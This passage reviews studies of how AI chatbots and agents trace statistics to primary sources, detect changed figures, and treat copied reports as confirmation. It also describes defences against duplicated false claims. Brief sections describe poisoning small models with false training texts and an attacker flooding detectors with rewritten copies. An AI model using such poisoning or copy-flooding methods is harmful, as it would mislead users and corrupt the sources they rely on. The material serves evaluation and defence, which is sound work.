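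| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with any link | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | Not comparable |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | Not comparable |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0% |

Gemini's citations are redirect links that don't show the final address, so a program can't reliably count how many lead to the BBC.

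Claude answered nine out of ten questions correctly but never cited the organisation whose stories the questions came from. It could do this because other outlets cover the same events, and Suzgun and colleagues accepted a correct answer from any source. The multiple-choice format also helped. With five options and search switched off, the models still got 51% to 61% of the North American questions right. On one day, Suzgun and colleagues removed the options, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. A correct answer is therefore very weak evidence that a system has found the original source.

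The BBC column doesn't rank the systems by ability either, because it also depends on whether they follow the BBC's access rules. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to avoid, and the BBC has threatened legal action against AI companies that take its content without permission. A company that obeys will rarely cite the BBC, however good its search is. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary of the study, attributes the gap "almost certainly" to these policies as much as to retrieval. Grok's rate may be higher only because it fetched pages that other systems avoided.

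AI search tools may not cite the original article even when they have permission to use it. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* (March 2025) reported that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles, and that a licensing deal with a publisher didn't ensure accurate citation. The tools it tested have since changed.

A bigger difficulty is that the BBC is often a secondary source for statistics. One question was about how many detainees linked to Islamic State had moved from Syria to Iraq, a number that the BBC attributed to a spokesperson. A chatbot that found the spokesperson's own statement would have come closer to the origin than the BBC story, but its answer would have been counted under this measure as a failure to cite the BBC. The study shows whether chatbots reach a particular document, which may be one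 or more steps removed from the original source.

The competition in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* has a better target, the paper behind a claim, but it doesn't involve searching the open web.

Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to classify all 1,497 of the chatbots' errors. In 38.8%, the chatbot had failed to retrieve anything sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it had used a relevant source with different details. Together these made up 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the correct source made up only 3.3%. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the chatbots clearly had more trouble finding the right document than reading it.

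In a typical case, the question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi story gave 7%, but the chatbot relied on English maritime sources, which gave 10% to 12%. Suzgun and colleagues counted this as an error because the answer didn't match the story. They don't establish which figure is better, and the two cover different periods and groups. For another question, they scored answers against the BBC's figure of 2,500 miles for the India-Bangladesh border, though the usual figure is 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles.

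People asking about a statistic may also credit it to the wrong source. Suzgun and colleagues tested something similar by changing one fact in questions about North American news. One story reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and credited the count to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question credited the count to the Heritage Foundation instead. In 100 altered questions per chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro noticed the false detail 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 36%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the changes but answered only 46% of the questions correctly.

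### Why systems stop early

Search ranking is one reason AI systems may not reach the primary source. A search engine tries to return pages that match the question, and the page that first published a number may not rank first. Perplexity's deep research mode relied heavily on the first pages it retrieved, according to Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. A system can try to correct for this by scoring the quality of its sources. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes an agent that does so, but states that the scoring can't fully prevent bias from early search results.

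Language makes the ranking problem worse. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site in the BBC study, although five of the six services publish in other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited it more often than any Hindi news outlet. All of the chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The experiment may have caused part of this, because Suzgun and colleagues sent every question from servers in the United States. But a preference for English pages would make an original source like the Docomo survey harder to reach.

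AI systems with search can easily stop at sites that collect other people's figures, such as Statista. These sites often put the number in a short sentence that resembles the user's question, while the original may be a table in a long PDF with different wording. Once a system finds a suitable number, it can write its answer without looking for the original source.

AI systems can't open some originals. In the expert questions that Rao and colleagues used, 6.6% to 17.0% of links led to pages that blocked automated access, mostly at academic publishers. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues couldn't read roughly 15% of the pages in their test because of paywalls or missing pages. *VeriTrace* bars its agent from anything behind a paywall or login. If an agent can't open the original but can open a news article about it, it will probably cite the article. That is reasonable as long as the report includes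 a note that the agent didn't open the original.

Most tests also give a system no reason to look for the primary source. Suzgun and colleagues gave full marks for a correct answer from any source, and Onweller and colleagues checked only whether the cited page supports the sentence. This second check can even favour the wrong page. In the invented charity example, an agent passes if it repeats the web page's claim that 60% close and cites the web page. If it cites the survey for the same claim, it fails because the survey covered only expected closures, even though the survey is the origin. To pass with the survey, the agent has to notice the change and rewrite the claim. A developer who trains or selects agents by such a score therefore rewards them for citing the page that most closely matches their claim.

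Some agents often answer without searching. On a set of questions from research agendas, GLM-5.1 answered without using any of its tools 65% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4 did so 62% of the time. Qwen3.6 did so only 22% of the time, so the questions alone don't explain the behaviour. Searching helped even a stronger model only a little in this test. GPT-5.5 passed 59.6% of the hardest questions with its tools and 55.6% without them.

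*DUET* (2026) instructs its agent to prefer primary sources and to use a secondary one only when it can't retrieve a primary one. Before using a secondary source, the agent must search the pages it has already opened, because a press release often contains a company's audited accounts. If it does use a secondary source, it must name that source and treat the figure as less certain. It may call a figure "confirmed" only if it has read the figure in the primary text.

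## Can models notice that a figure changed on the way?

Given a claim and the passage cited as its source, current models usually detect a changed digit or a passage about something else. They are much less reliable when the number stays the same but the claim becomes broader, as happened with several famous statistics that people have traced by hand.

### Same digits, different meaning

Suppose a survey finds that 12% of large German hospitals used AI to read scans in 2024. Someone repeating the figure could keep the 12% but change any of the five details that define what it refers to.

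| Part | In the survey | In a later article |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | German hospitals | European hospitals |
| Concept | Using AI to read scans | Using AI |
| Period | 2024 | Today |
| Unit | Share of hospitals | Share of scans |
| Scope | Large hospitals only | All hospitals |

Every version contains "12%", so anyone who checks the article by searching the survey for that number will find it. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026), which classifies mistakes in presenting data, lists timeframe and population among the details that fact-checkers often need.

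### Right number, wrong account

Company filings are useful for testing binding because accounting rules determine what each number means. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI agents on 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all of them filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The questions covered financial statements, executives' deferred pay and the shares that investment managers hold. A program then extracted each number from the agents' answers and gave it three separate verdicts.

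The value verdict covers a number's digits but not its scale. A number passes if it matches the one in the cited document, or if the agent copied its inputs correctly and did the arithmetic right. An agent that turned $542 into "$0.54 million" therefore passed. The same agent failed the binding verdict, which covers all five parts of the number's meaning, because its unit was wrong. The support verdict requires an authoritative cited document that backs both the number and its meaning.

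One question asked how many shares of the video game company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. It copied the number correctly from a filing, but 256 was one firm's holding, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. The answer passed on value, failed on binding because the entity and scope were wrong, and failed on support.

Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error. To calculate how often it happens, they set V to 1 for each number that passes on value and B to 1 for each that passes on binding, and otherwise set them to 0. With N scored numbers, the rate is:

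```
rate = (1/N) × sum of V × (1 − B)
```

The product V × (1 − B) is 1 only when a number passes on value and fails on binding. Claude Opus 5.5 had 90 such errors among 1,454 scored numbers, a rate of 6.2%. This rate can't be calculated from the two pass rates alone. If 90 of 100 numbers pass on value and 90 pass on binding, the rate could be anywhere between zero, if the same ten numbers fail both, and 10%, if no number fails both.

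| Agent | Pass on value | Pass on binding | Right number, wrong account | The same, for group holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 57% |

The agents rarely miscopied a number. Of the numbers that failed at least one check, 68% to 82% were right numbers for the wrong account, depending on the agent. These include cases where an agent correctly subtracted the wrong two numbers, which are wrong answers more than mislabelled figures. Without those cases, the range is 54% to 72%.

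Questions about group holdings were by far the hardest. In half of the errors on them, the agents reported one firm's own shares as the group's total. On questions about a single firm, which used the same type of form, the agents got the binding right 88% to 100% of the time, so they could read the form but often misjudged whom a number covered. The percentages in the last column are rough because the test had only nine usable groups.

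A wrong binding can also produce a right answer. For a question about fiscal 2022, one agent took a 50% limit from Apple's pay disclosures for fiscal 2024. The limit was the same in both years, so checking only the final number would not have caught the error. The three agents made 37 errors in which the number matched the reference answer but the binding was wrong.

In these tests, the agents followed a fixed procedure and couldn't browse. Each ran up to six keyword searches, received five excerpts per search, quoted the lines it needed, did its calculations and wrote a short report. When Zhu and colleagues tried standard searches of this size, they retrieved all the necessary excerpts for only 57% of the questions. Missing evidence therefore probably caused some of the errors, and an agent that could keep searching might do better.

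The bindings were also hard to judge. When Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in the scoring program, Claude's pass rate on binding rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, though its answers hadn't changed. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample and put the agents' overall pass rate at 88.0%, close to the program's 90.6%.

The agents in this test worked directly from primary sources and introduced the errors themselves, so the results don't show how often an agent would notice errors that somebody else had introduced.

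### Why a matching number proves little

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model notices that a figure changed. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues studied papers in which AI agents reported their own experiments, and compared numbers in the papers with the agents' saved result files. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. They could trace 158 of the other 211 to the right result.

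Of the 53 unsupported numbers that remained, only six were missing from the files. The other 47 were in the files but represented something different from what the paper said. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were mislabeled in this way. One paper reported a standard deviation as the error itself, and another reported the baseline's result as the new method's. Others presented a single run as the average of three.

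A program that only searches for the number is nearly useless against such errors. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also deliberately made each number wrong by adding seven to its last digit, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

This also weakens their main finding a little. An unsupported number turned up in the files 89% of the time (47 of 53), about as often as a deliberately wrong one did. The agent may therefore have invented some of the 47, and they matched another entry by chance. In one case, a paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the matching line recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

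The better program also compares the words around the number with the labels on each matching entry, then repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly different numbers. It approves a number only if the labels fit well enough and the real value fits better than all the altered ones. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 (92%) were traceable. But it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a lack of approval is not evidence of a mistake.

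Alfaqeeh and colleagues then gave the job to Claude Opus 5.5, along with the text surrounding each number, the three closest matches from the files and the guide that the human annotators had used. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 (40%) that belonged to something else, even though the guide included instructions to look for exactly this error. Of the 52 numbers that both the program and the model accepted, 51 were traceable.

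Forty-seven cases is a small sample, and terse labels in result files differ from sentences in reports. But someone tracing a popular statistic has much the same problem, because finding a round percentage in a respectable document is weak evidence that it is the source unless the surrounding words also match.

### Spotting an error and naming it

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tests a wider range of changes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues built a dataset called VeriCite from 1,453 citations, each made up of a sentence and the passage it cites. The passage supports the sentence in 504 citations. The other 949 are wrong, and are sorted into nine types of error. The researchers gave eight models each sentence and passage, along with definitions of the error types, and the models had to choose one of the nine or answer "correct".

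The scores use F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each label. Precision is the share of a model's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the real cases that the model finds. For example, if a model labels 50 citations "over-specific", 25 of them rightly, and the set contains 61 over-specific citations in total, its precision is 50%, its recall is 41%, and its F1 is 45%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare error counts as much as a common one.

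Liu and colleagues reported macro-F1 scores above 89% for every model when they reduced the ten labels to correct and incorrect. With all ten labels and the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on, the scores ranged from 47% to 60%. Qwen-3.5 scored highest, just ahead of GPT-6.1-sol. The table gives the F1 scores for each label on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Label | What is wrong | Citations | F1 across the eight models |
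|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The passage doesn't support the claim at all | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Numeric error | A number has changed | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | The finding is reversed | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity error | A name or other detail has changed | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Tortured phrase | A strange phrase replaces a standard term | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
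| Over-generalisation | The claim is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | The claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | The passage supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | Anything else | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

A model can score low without accepting the error. It may have called an over-generalisation "partial evidence", for instance, which would still warn a reader. But someone correcting a statistic also needs the right label, because they can't rewrite the claim without knowing what changed.

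The scores for telling correct citations from incorrect ones look better than they should, because almost half of the wrong citations had no support in the passage at all and were easy to spot. The two sets of scores also conflict. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a model with 0.86 for "correct" couldn't exceed 0.93 overall even if it were perfect on the other label. Yet Liu and colleagues report overall scores of up to 97%. The models were clearly better at spotting errors than at naming them, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

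Reasoning helped most with the subtle errors. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.03 to 0.39 on over-generalisation and from 0.03 to 0.40 on over-specific claims. Across the seven models that could run with and without reasoning, it added an average of 13 points when they chose among all ten labels, but only 1.4 points when they chose between correct and incorrect. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did slightly worse with reasoning on.

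Even a numeric error can get through when a model treats it as unimportant. In one example, a passage gave 1,593 annotations for a new dataset and 1,315 for an older one, but the citing sentence claimed that the new one had 300 more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference as 278 and accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Many readers would agree, but the next author in a citation chain may round the figure again.

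VeriCite is easier than real tracing in two ways. It gave the models the relevant passage, so they didn't have to find it in a long report. Annotators also created most of the errors by changing correct sentences to fit the definitions, and these deliberate changes may be easier to spot than natural errors.

VeriCite also has an unrealistically high proportion of errors. About two-thirds of its citations are wrong, compared with roughly one in six in medical papers. If a model caught 90% of wrong citations and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones, 94% of its warnings on VeriCite would be right. Among 600 medical citations, 100 of them wrong, it would give 90 correct warnings and 50 false ones, so only 64% would be right.

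Natural errors can also be hard to classify. Liu and colleagues found a paper that described its three focus groups as a number "recommended" in recent studies. One of the studies it cited had only counted how many groups other researchers used, which ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5. The researchers who did that count later checked 205 articles that had referred to their study and found that about half had turned its description into a recommendation. VeriCite classifies this error as "over-specific", though a recommendation isn't really a narrower claim than the finding but a different kind of claim.

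An earlier test, *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), used about 5,200 sentences from summaries and answers in English and Chinese. For each one, a model had to find the source sentences and label its relation to each as quotation, compression (such as a summary), inference or something else. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached an F1 of about 65% for finding the sources but only 39% for labelling the relation. The second score appears to require the right source as well as the right label, so a wrong source would lower both scores.

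These models are old now, and the labels only partly fit the problem of drift because they describe how someone wrote a sentence, not whether it is true. For example, the "inference" label covers both generalisations and sound deductions. The dataset also contains no text generated by the models under test, so it can't show whether they would notice an invented claim.

### Distortions that people really made

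Two datasets contain naturally occurring changes, but the published tests on them used models from 2024 or earlier. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) paired 800 findings from scientific papers with reports of the same findings in news stories or tweets. In 49% of pairs the report was more general than the paper, in 54% it described a different causal relation, and in 60% it expressed a different degree of certainty.

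These shares are probably higher than in science reporting overall, because Wührl and colleagues removed pairs in which the report nearly repeated the paper's wording. Some of the changes also made a claim more cautious. Only 12% to 14% of reports turned a correlation, or a finding of no relation, into a causal claim. The annotators often disagreed, especially about causality and generality, so there may be no clear right answer. Small models trained for the task had macro-F1 scores below 0.6 for causality, certainty and generality, and general-purpose language models did worse.

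*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collects false health claims that cite real studies. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study had tested a related drug, chloroquine, against an earlier coronavirus in cell cultures. Its result was genuine, but the claim applied it to a different drug, a different virus, and people instead of cells.

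Fact-checking models trained on scientific claims accepted 37% to 56% of the false claims in the test. GPT-4 accepted at most 4% without any source text, but 27% when Glockner and colleagues gave it the relevant passages from the misused studies. The passages seemed to support the claims, and this outweighed what the model had learned in training. Giving a model the source can therefore make it more likely to accept a distortion of that source.

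Models told to look for faults can also find them in true claims. In preliminary tests, Glockner and colleagues asked language models which fallacies a claim used. The models found at least one in 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones.

### Which changes would a model catch?

None of these studies used the famous statistics that people have traced by hand, so applying their results to those statistics takes some guesswork. A model would probably detect a changed digit, as when a journal article raised the share of biodiversity on Indigenous land from 80% to 85%. It would probably also detect that the source the World Bank cited was about forest cover around seven communities in the Philippines. Reversed conclusions are a little harder, but a model that reads Hughes's paper, and not just its title, should detect that he rejected the claim that 70% of change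 programmes fail.

A change of concept should be easy to spot when the wording is very different. For example, the encyclopedia chapter that may be the source of the biodiversity figure counts ecoregions with Indigenous inhabitants, whereas the figure describes a share of the world's species. Similar terms are easier to confuse. In NumTrace, Claude was asked for ExxonMobil's debt due within one year and gave only the long-term portion, which was $63 million too low. "Adoption" and "market share", the two terms in OpenAI's Japanese phone example, are just as easy to confuse.

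Missing qualifications are more likely to get through. Someone who cites the 1980 letter on opioids without mentioning the hospital setting hasn't added anything false for a model to find, so the model has to notice the omission and decide that it matters. The same goes for Hammer and Champy's "unscientific estimate" of 50 to 70%, which may have become the claim that 70% of change programmes fail. If a model treats 300 as a fair version of 278, it could also treat 70% as a fair version of "50 to 70%".

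Sometimes the passage itself is misleading, like the sentence in the MIT report that seems to support the headline about failing AI pilots. A test that supplies one passage per claim can't show whether a model would look further and find the figures that reveal the mistake.

Drift over several hops may be the hardest to notice, because each step can look acceptable. These tests compare a claim with one source or set of files. Wu and colleagues built a detector to follow longer chains, but it only scores whether a citation is valid. In the invented charity example, "expected to close" might become "at risk of closing", then "likely to close" and finally "close". A model could accept each step and still repeat a claim that isn't in the survey, unless it also compared the last version with the first.

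## Can models tell when many sources are really one?

Small and older models often can't tell when several sources are really one. In tests from late 2026, two of them accepted a false claim far more often after seeing three copies of one report, even with a note explaining that the copies shared a source. The strongest model tested responded to the note but overreacted. The researchers told the models about the shared source, so the tests don't show whether a model could discover it on its own.

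Source dependence means that one report takes its information from another, or that both take it from a third. In a circular citation, sources seem to confirm a claim but cite one another as evidence for it.

### How a joke got a citation

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, added to Wikipedia's entry on the coati, an animal in the raccoon family, that it was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. He gave no source because he had made the name up. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) quotes the journalist Eric Randall's account that Breves searched for the name about a year later and found it on hundreds of other websites. It also reached British newspapers and a book published by the University of Chicago. Wikipedia's entry then cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article as evidence for the name, according to the website facts.museum.

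Anyone who checked that citation would have found that it supported the sentence, because a national newspaper had used the name. Only the dates revealed the problem, since a Google search found no use of the name before Breves's edit. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's newspaper, lists four newspapers and two academic publishers that printed the name, but none of the six adds any evidence to what Breves, a teenager, typed.

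Accounts of the case also depend on each other. Walsh credits Randall, and the text on facts.museum matches Randall's word for word where the two overlap, so the three count as one source.

A nickname can become real if enough people use it, but a statistic can't become true that way.

### What a copy is worth

Suppose a tracer starts by giving a figure a 20% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a source is three times as likely to report the figure if the figure is right as if it is wrong. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 3.

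```
Three independent reports:   1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4    27/31 = 87%
Three copies of one report:  1/4 × 3         = 3/4      3/7  = 43%
```

The second and third copies add no evidence because the people who made them would have repeated the figure whether it was right or wrong. A tracer who counts them as separate reports will think the figure is very probably right, when it is still more likely wrong than right. With ten copies, the same mistake puts the probability that the figure is right above 99.99%.

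Many sources are partly independent. A journalist who takes a figure from another newspaper but calls the researcher to check it adds some evidence, though usually less than a new measurement would.

### How much news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. A program split the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and looked for articles from different outlets that shared most of them. It matched 37,705 articles (18.9%) to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and many copies had no match in it.

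The program sorted the linked articles into 12,243 groups. Most groups spanned two outlets, but 165 spanned 11 to 50. The researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs to find out why the articles matched.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets used the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets had the same owner | 40 |
| One outlet licensed the text, or both did | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
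| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| The program was wrong | 27 |

All 27 mistakes came from standard text such as login pages. Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles eliminated most of them and left the overall share at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs, some unlinked, without seeing its answers. They agreed with each other every time about whether one report depended on the other.

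These articles were nearly identical. The program would miss cases where a journalist takes a single figure from another article and writes new text around it, which is how many popular statistics spread.

### How three copies affected four models

Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies of a claim as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, and attributed them to invented newspapers. They asked four models whether each claim was true. Two were Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run locally, and the others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

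| Model | One report | Three copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies and a note | Ten copies and a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The note explained that all the reports were reprints of the same wire story and were one source.

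A model's answer shouldn't change between one report and three copies of it, because the evidence is the same. A high acceptance rate isn't a mistake in itself. The models had no way to tell whether a claim about an invented person was false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. It is also fairly reasonable to believe a newspaper about someone's birthplace.

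The acceptance rate changed greatly for Llama 3.2 and phi4, and the note had no significant effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of claims after one report, so its rate could barely rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% could be chance, because 22 claims moved towards acceptance and 12 moved away.

The note should have brought Gemini 2.5 Pro back to about 64%, its rate for a single report. Instead, the model rejected or gave no verdict on every claim, including the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, the model gave it for every claim that came with the note, which is more sensible. A false note could also lower acceptance. When differently worded reports were labelled as rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Labelling identical copies as independent made no significant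 difference.

Other variations suggest that the small models were responding to surface features. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when they came from three outlets. For phi4, the figures were 62% and 90%. Both models also accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, although some of phi4's longer answers were cut off before a verdict. Replacing the invented newspapers with Reuters, AP and the BBC didn't raise acceptance for any model.

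Prior knowledge partly protected the models. When three copies contradicted a fact that models generally know, phi4 accepted the false version 24% of the time, compared with 7% when it saw the claim alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it 16% of the time, compared with 6%. A model is unlikely to know an obscure market statistic that well, so it would depend more on the reports.

The four models that Metales and colleagues tested in autumn 2026 were all small or already old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a very small allowance for reasoning. Newer models may do better.

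### Repetition against authority

A model that trusts an official source over many copies would be useful for tracing statistics. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which sources 13 open-weight models prefer, using invented facts. Each model had to choose between two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to individuals and social media accounts.

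Repetition reversed that preference. When the social media account's table appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 models favoured the account. The repetition moved their preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, even though it added no new source or information.

The researchers then named two accounts in the heading of a single table. Two sources now supported the claim, but its text appeared only once, and the models still favored the government source. They were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources that agreed.

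This conflicts with one result from Metales and colleagues. Both studies tested Llama 3.2. Three copies from a single outlet did not persuade it in the Metales study, but two copies from a single account changed its preference in the Schuster study. The difference may come from the questions, since Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two answers, while Metales and colleagues let them reject the claim.

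Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore their original preference. Retraining worked better: the researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition, and also prompted it to consider credibility. When government and social media sources disagreed, the effect of repetition fell by 78%, from 33.2 points to 7.2. This worked for kinds of source that weren't in the training data, but only in the same artificial setting, with short tables and no step-by-step reasoning.

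### Repetition in training

A false figure can also reach a model through its training data. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four small Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 well-known facts. Some texts gave a false version, for example that the capital of France is Marseille.

When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave false answers 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% when 50% of the texts were false, and over 55% when 90% or more were. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, so citing only the abstract would overstate the effect at 50%.

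As the share of false texts rose, the models mostly switched from right answers to wrong ones, often suddenly, without becoming much less certain. But the training texts covered only these facts, so the exposure was far more concentrated than anything on the web. Churina and colleagues also didn't compare copies with independent reports.

Repetition may matter less for facts that are new to a model. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a small model learned 86% of false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it trained on each claim once.

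This matters for tracing because a model's memory isn't an independent source. If a zombie statistic was common in the training data, a model that finds it in a search may also recall it from training, and that agreement is no stronger evidence than another copy of the statistic would be.

### Recorded links and missing ones

When every document credits its source, it is simple to tell which documents depend on others. A tracing program can follow the citations in forty articles back to one survey and count that survey once, without a language model. It can also detect citation loops by keeping a record of the documents it has visited.

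The difficulty starts when a writer doesn't credit a source. In the aardvark case, Wikipedia cited the *Telegraph*. If the newspaper took the name from Wikipedia without crediting it, no citation records the other half of the loop. A program that only follows credits would reach the newspaper and note "no source given", which is accurate but misses the loop. To find it, the program would have to check whether the name appeared in old versions of the Wikipedia entry before the newspaper used it.

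Dates show only that one document could have copied another. Two documents can share a figure because one copied the other, because both copied a third, or because two people measured the same thing. A program has to infer which explanation is most likely from the documents' dates, wording, errors and other details.

### Showing the model one copy

Metales and colleagues tested a defence that infers missing links between reports from their wording. A program groups near-copies, and the model that judges the claim receives only the earliest report from each group. They first tested this in a simulated news stream, where each lie had one original report and ten copies. They didn't run the grouping program in this simulation, but applied the error rates they had measured for it.

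| Model judging the claims | Lies accepted, all reports shown | Lies accepted, one per group | Truths accepted, all reports shown | Truths accepted, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

The defence reduced the share of lies that models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths by at most 4.2 points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, because removing copies makes little difference to a model that already accepts the first report.

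Many lies got through because one missed copy was enough to make a single source look like two. The detector caught 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. An attacker can raise that chance by publishing more copies.

Simply counting reports was worse. A rule that accepted any claim with at least three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer reports.

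Phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote 200 articles, and the text detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals. This failure is more serious because three differently worded reports also persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than three identical ones.

The researchers therefore compared details instead of wording. Their second test calculates what share of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later report is missing from the earlier one. If the share is below 40%, the program treats the later report as a copy. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented details to disguise the copying, the test caught 74% of the rewrites.

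They then ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles, after inserting the claims into them.

| Lies accepted by | How the copies were made | All reports shown | One per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| phi4 | Rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| phi4 | Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 | Reprints | 56% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 | Rewrites | 62% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 | Rewrites with invented details | 62% | 25% |

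The results for reprints are inflated because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. The defence reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the share fell by 10 points, because repetition had also led it to accept true claims.

The comparison of details caught only 17% of the 63 pairs of real articles that the researchers judged to come from the same source. Journalists who work from a press release usually add names and figures of their own, so their articles look independent. This result matters most for tracing a statistic, because a popular percentage often spreads in this way, with new material around it each time.

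### Copying leaves shared mistakes

An older approach to detecting copying doesn't rely on similar wording. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed that sources which share unusual errors have probably copied from each other, and illustrated this with five sources that list where five computer scientists work.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
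|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Source 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Source 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

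Only Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, so a majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Sources 3, 4 and 5 make the same three mistakes, which is hard to explain without copying. Sources 1 and 2 also agree on three people, but they are right about all three, and accurate sources would naturally agree.

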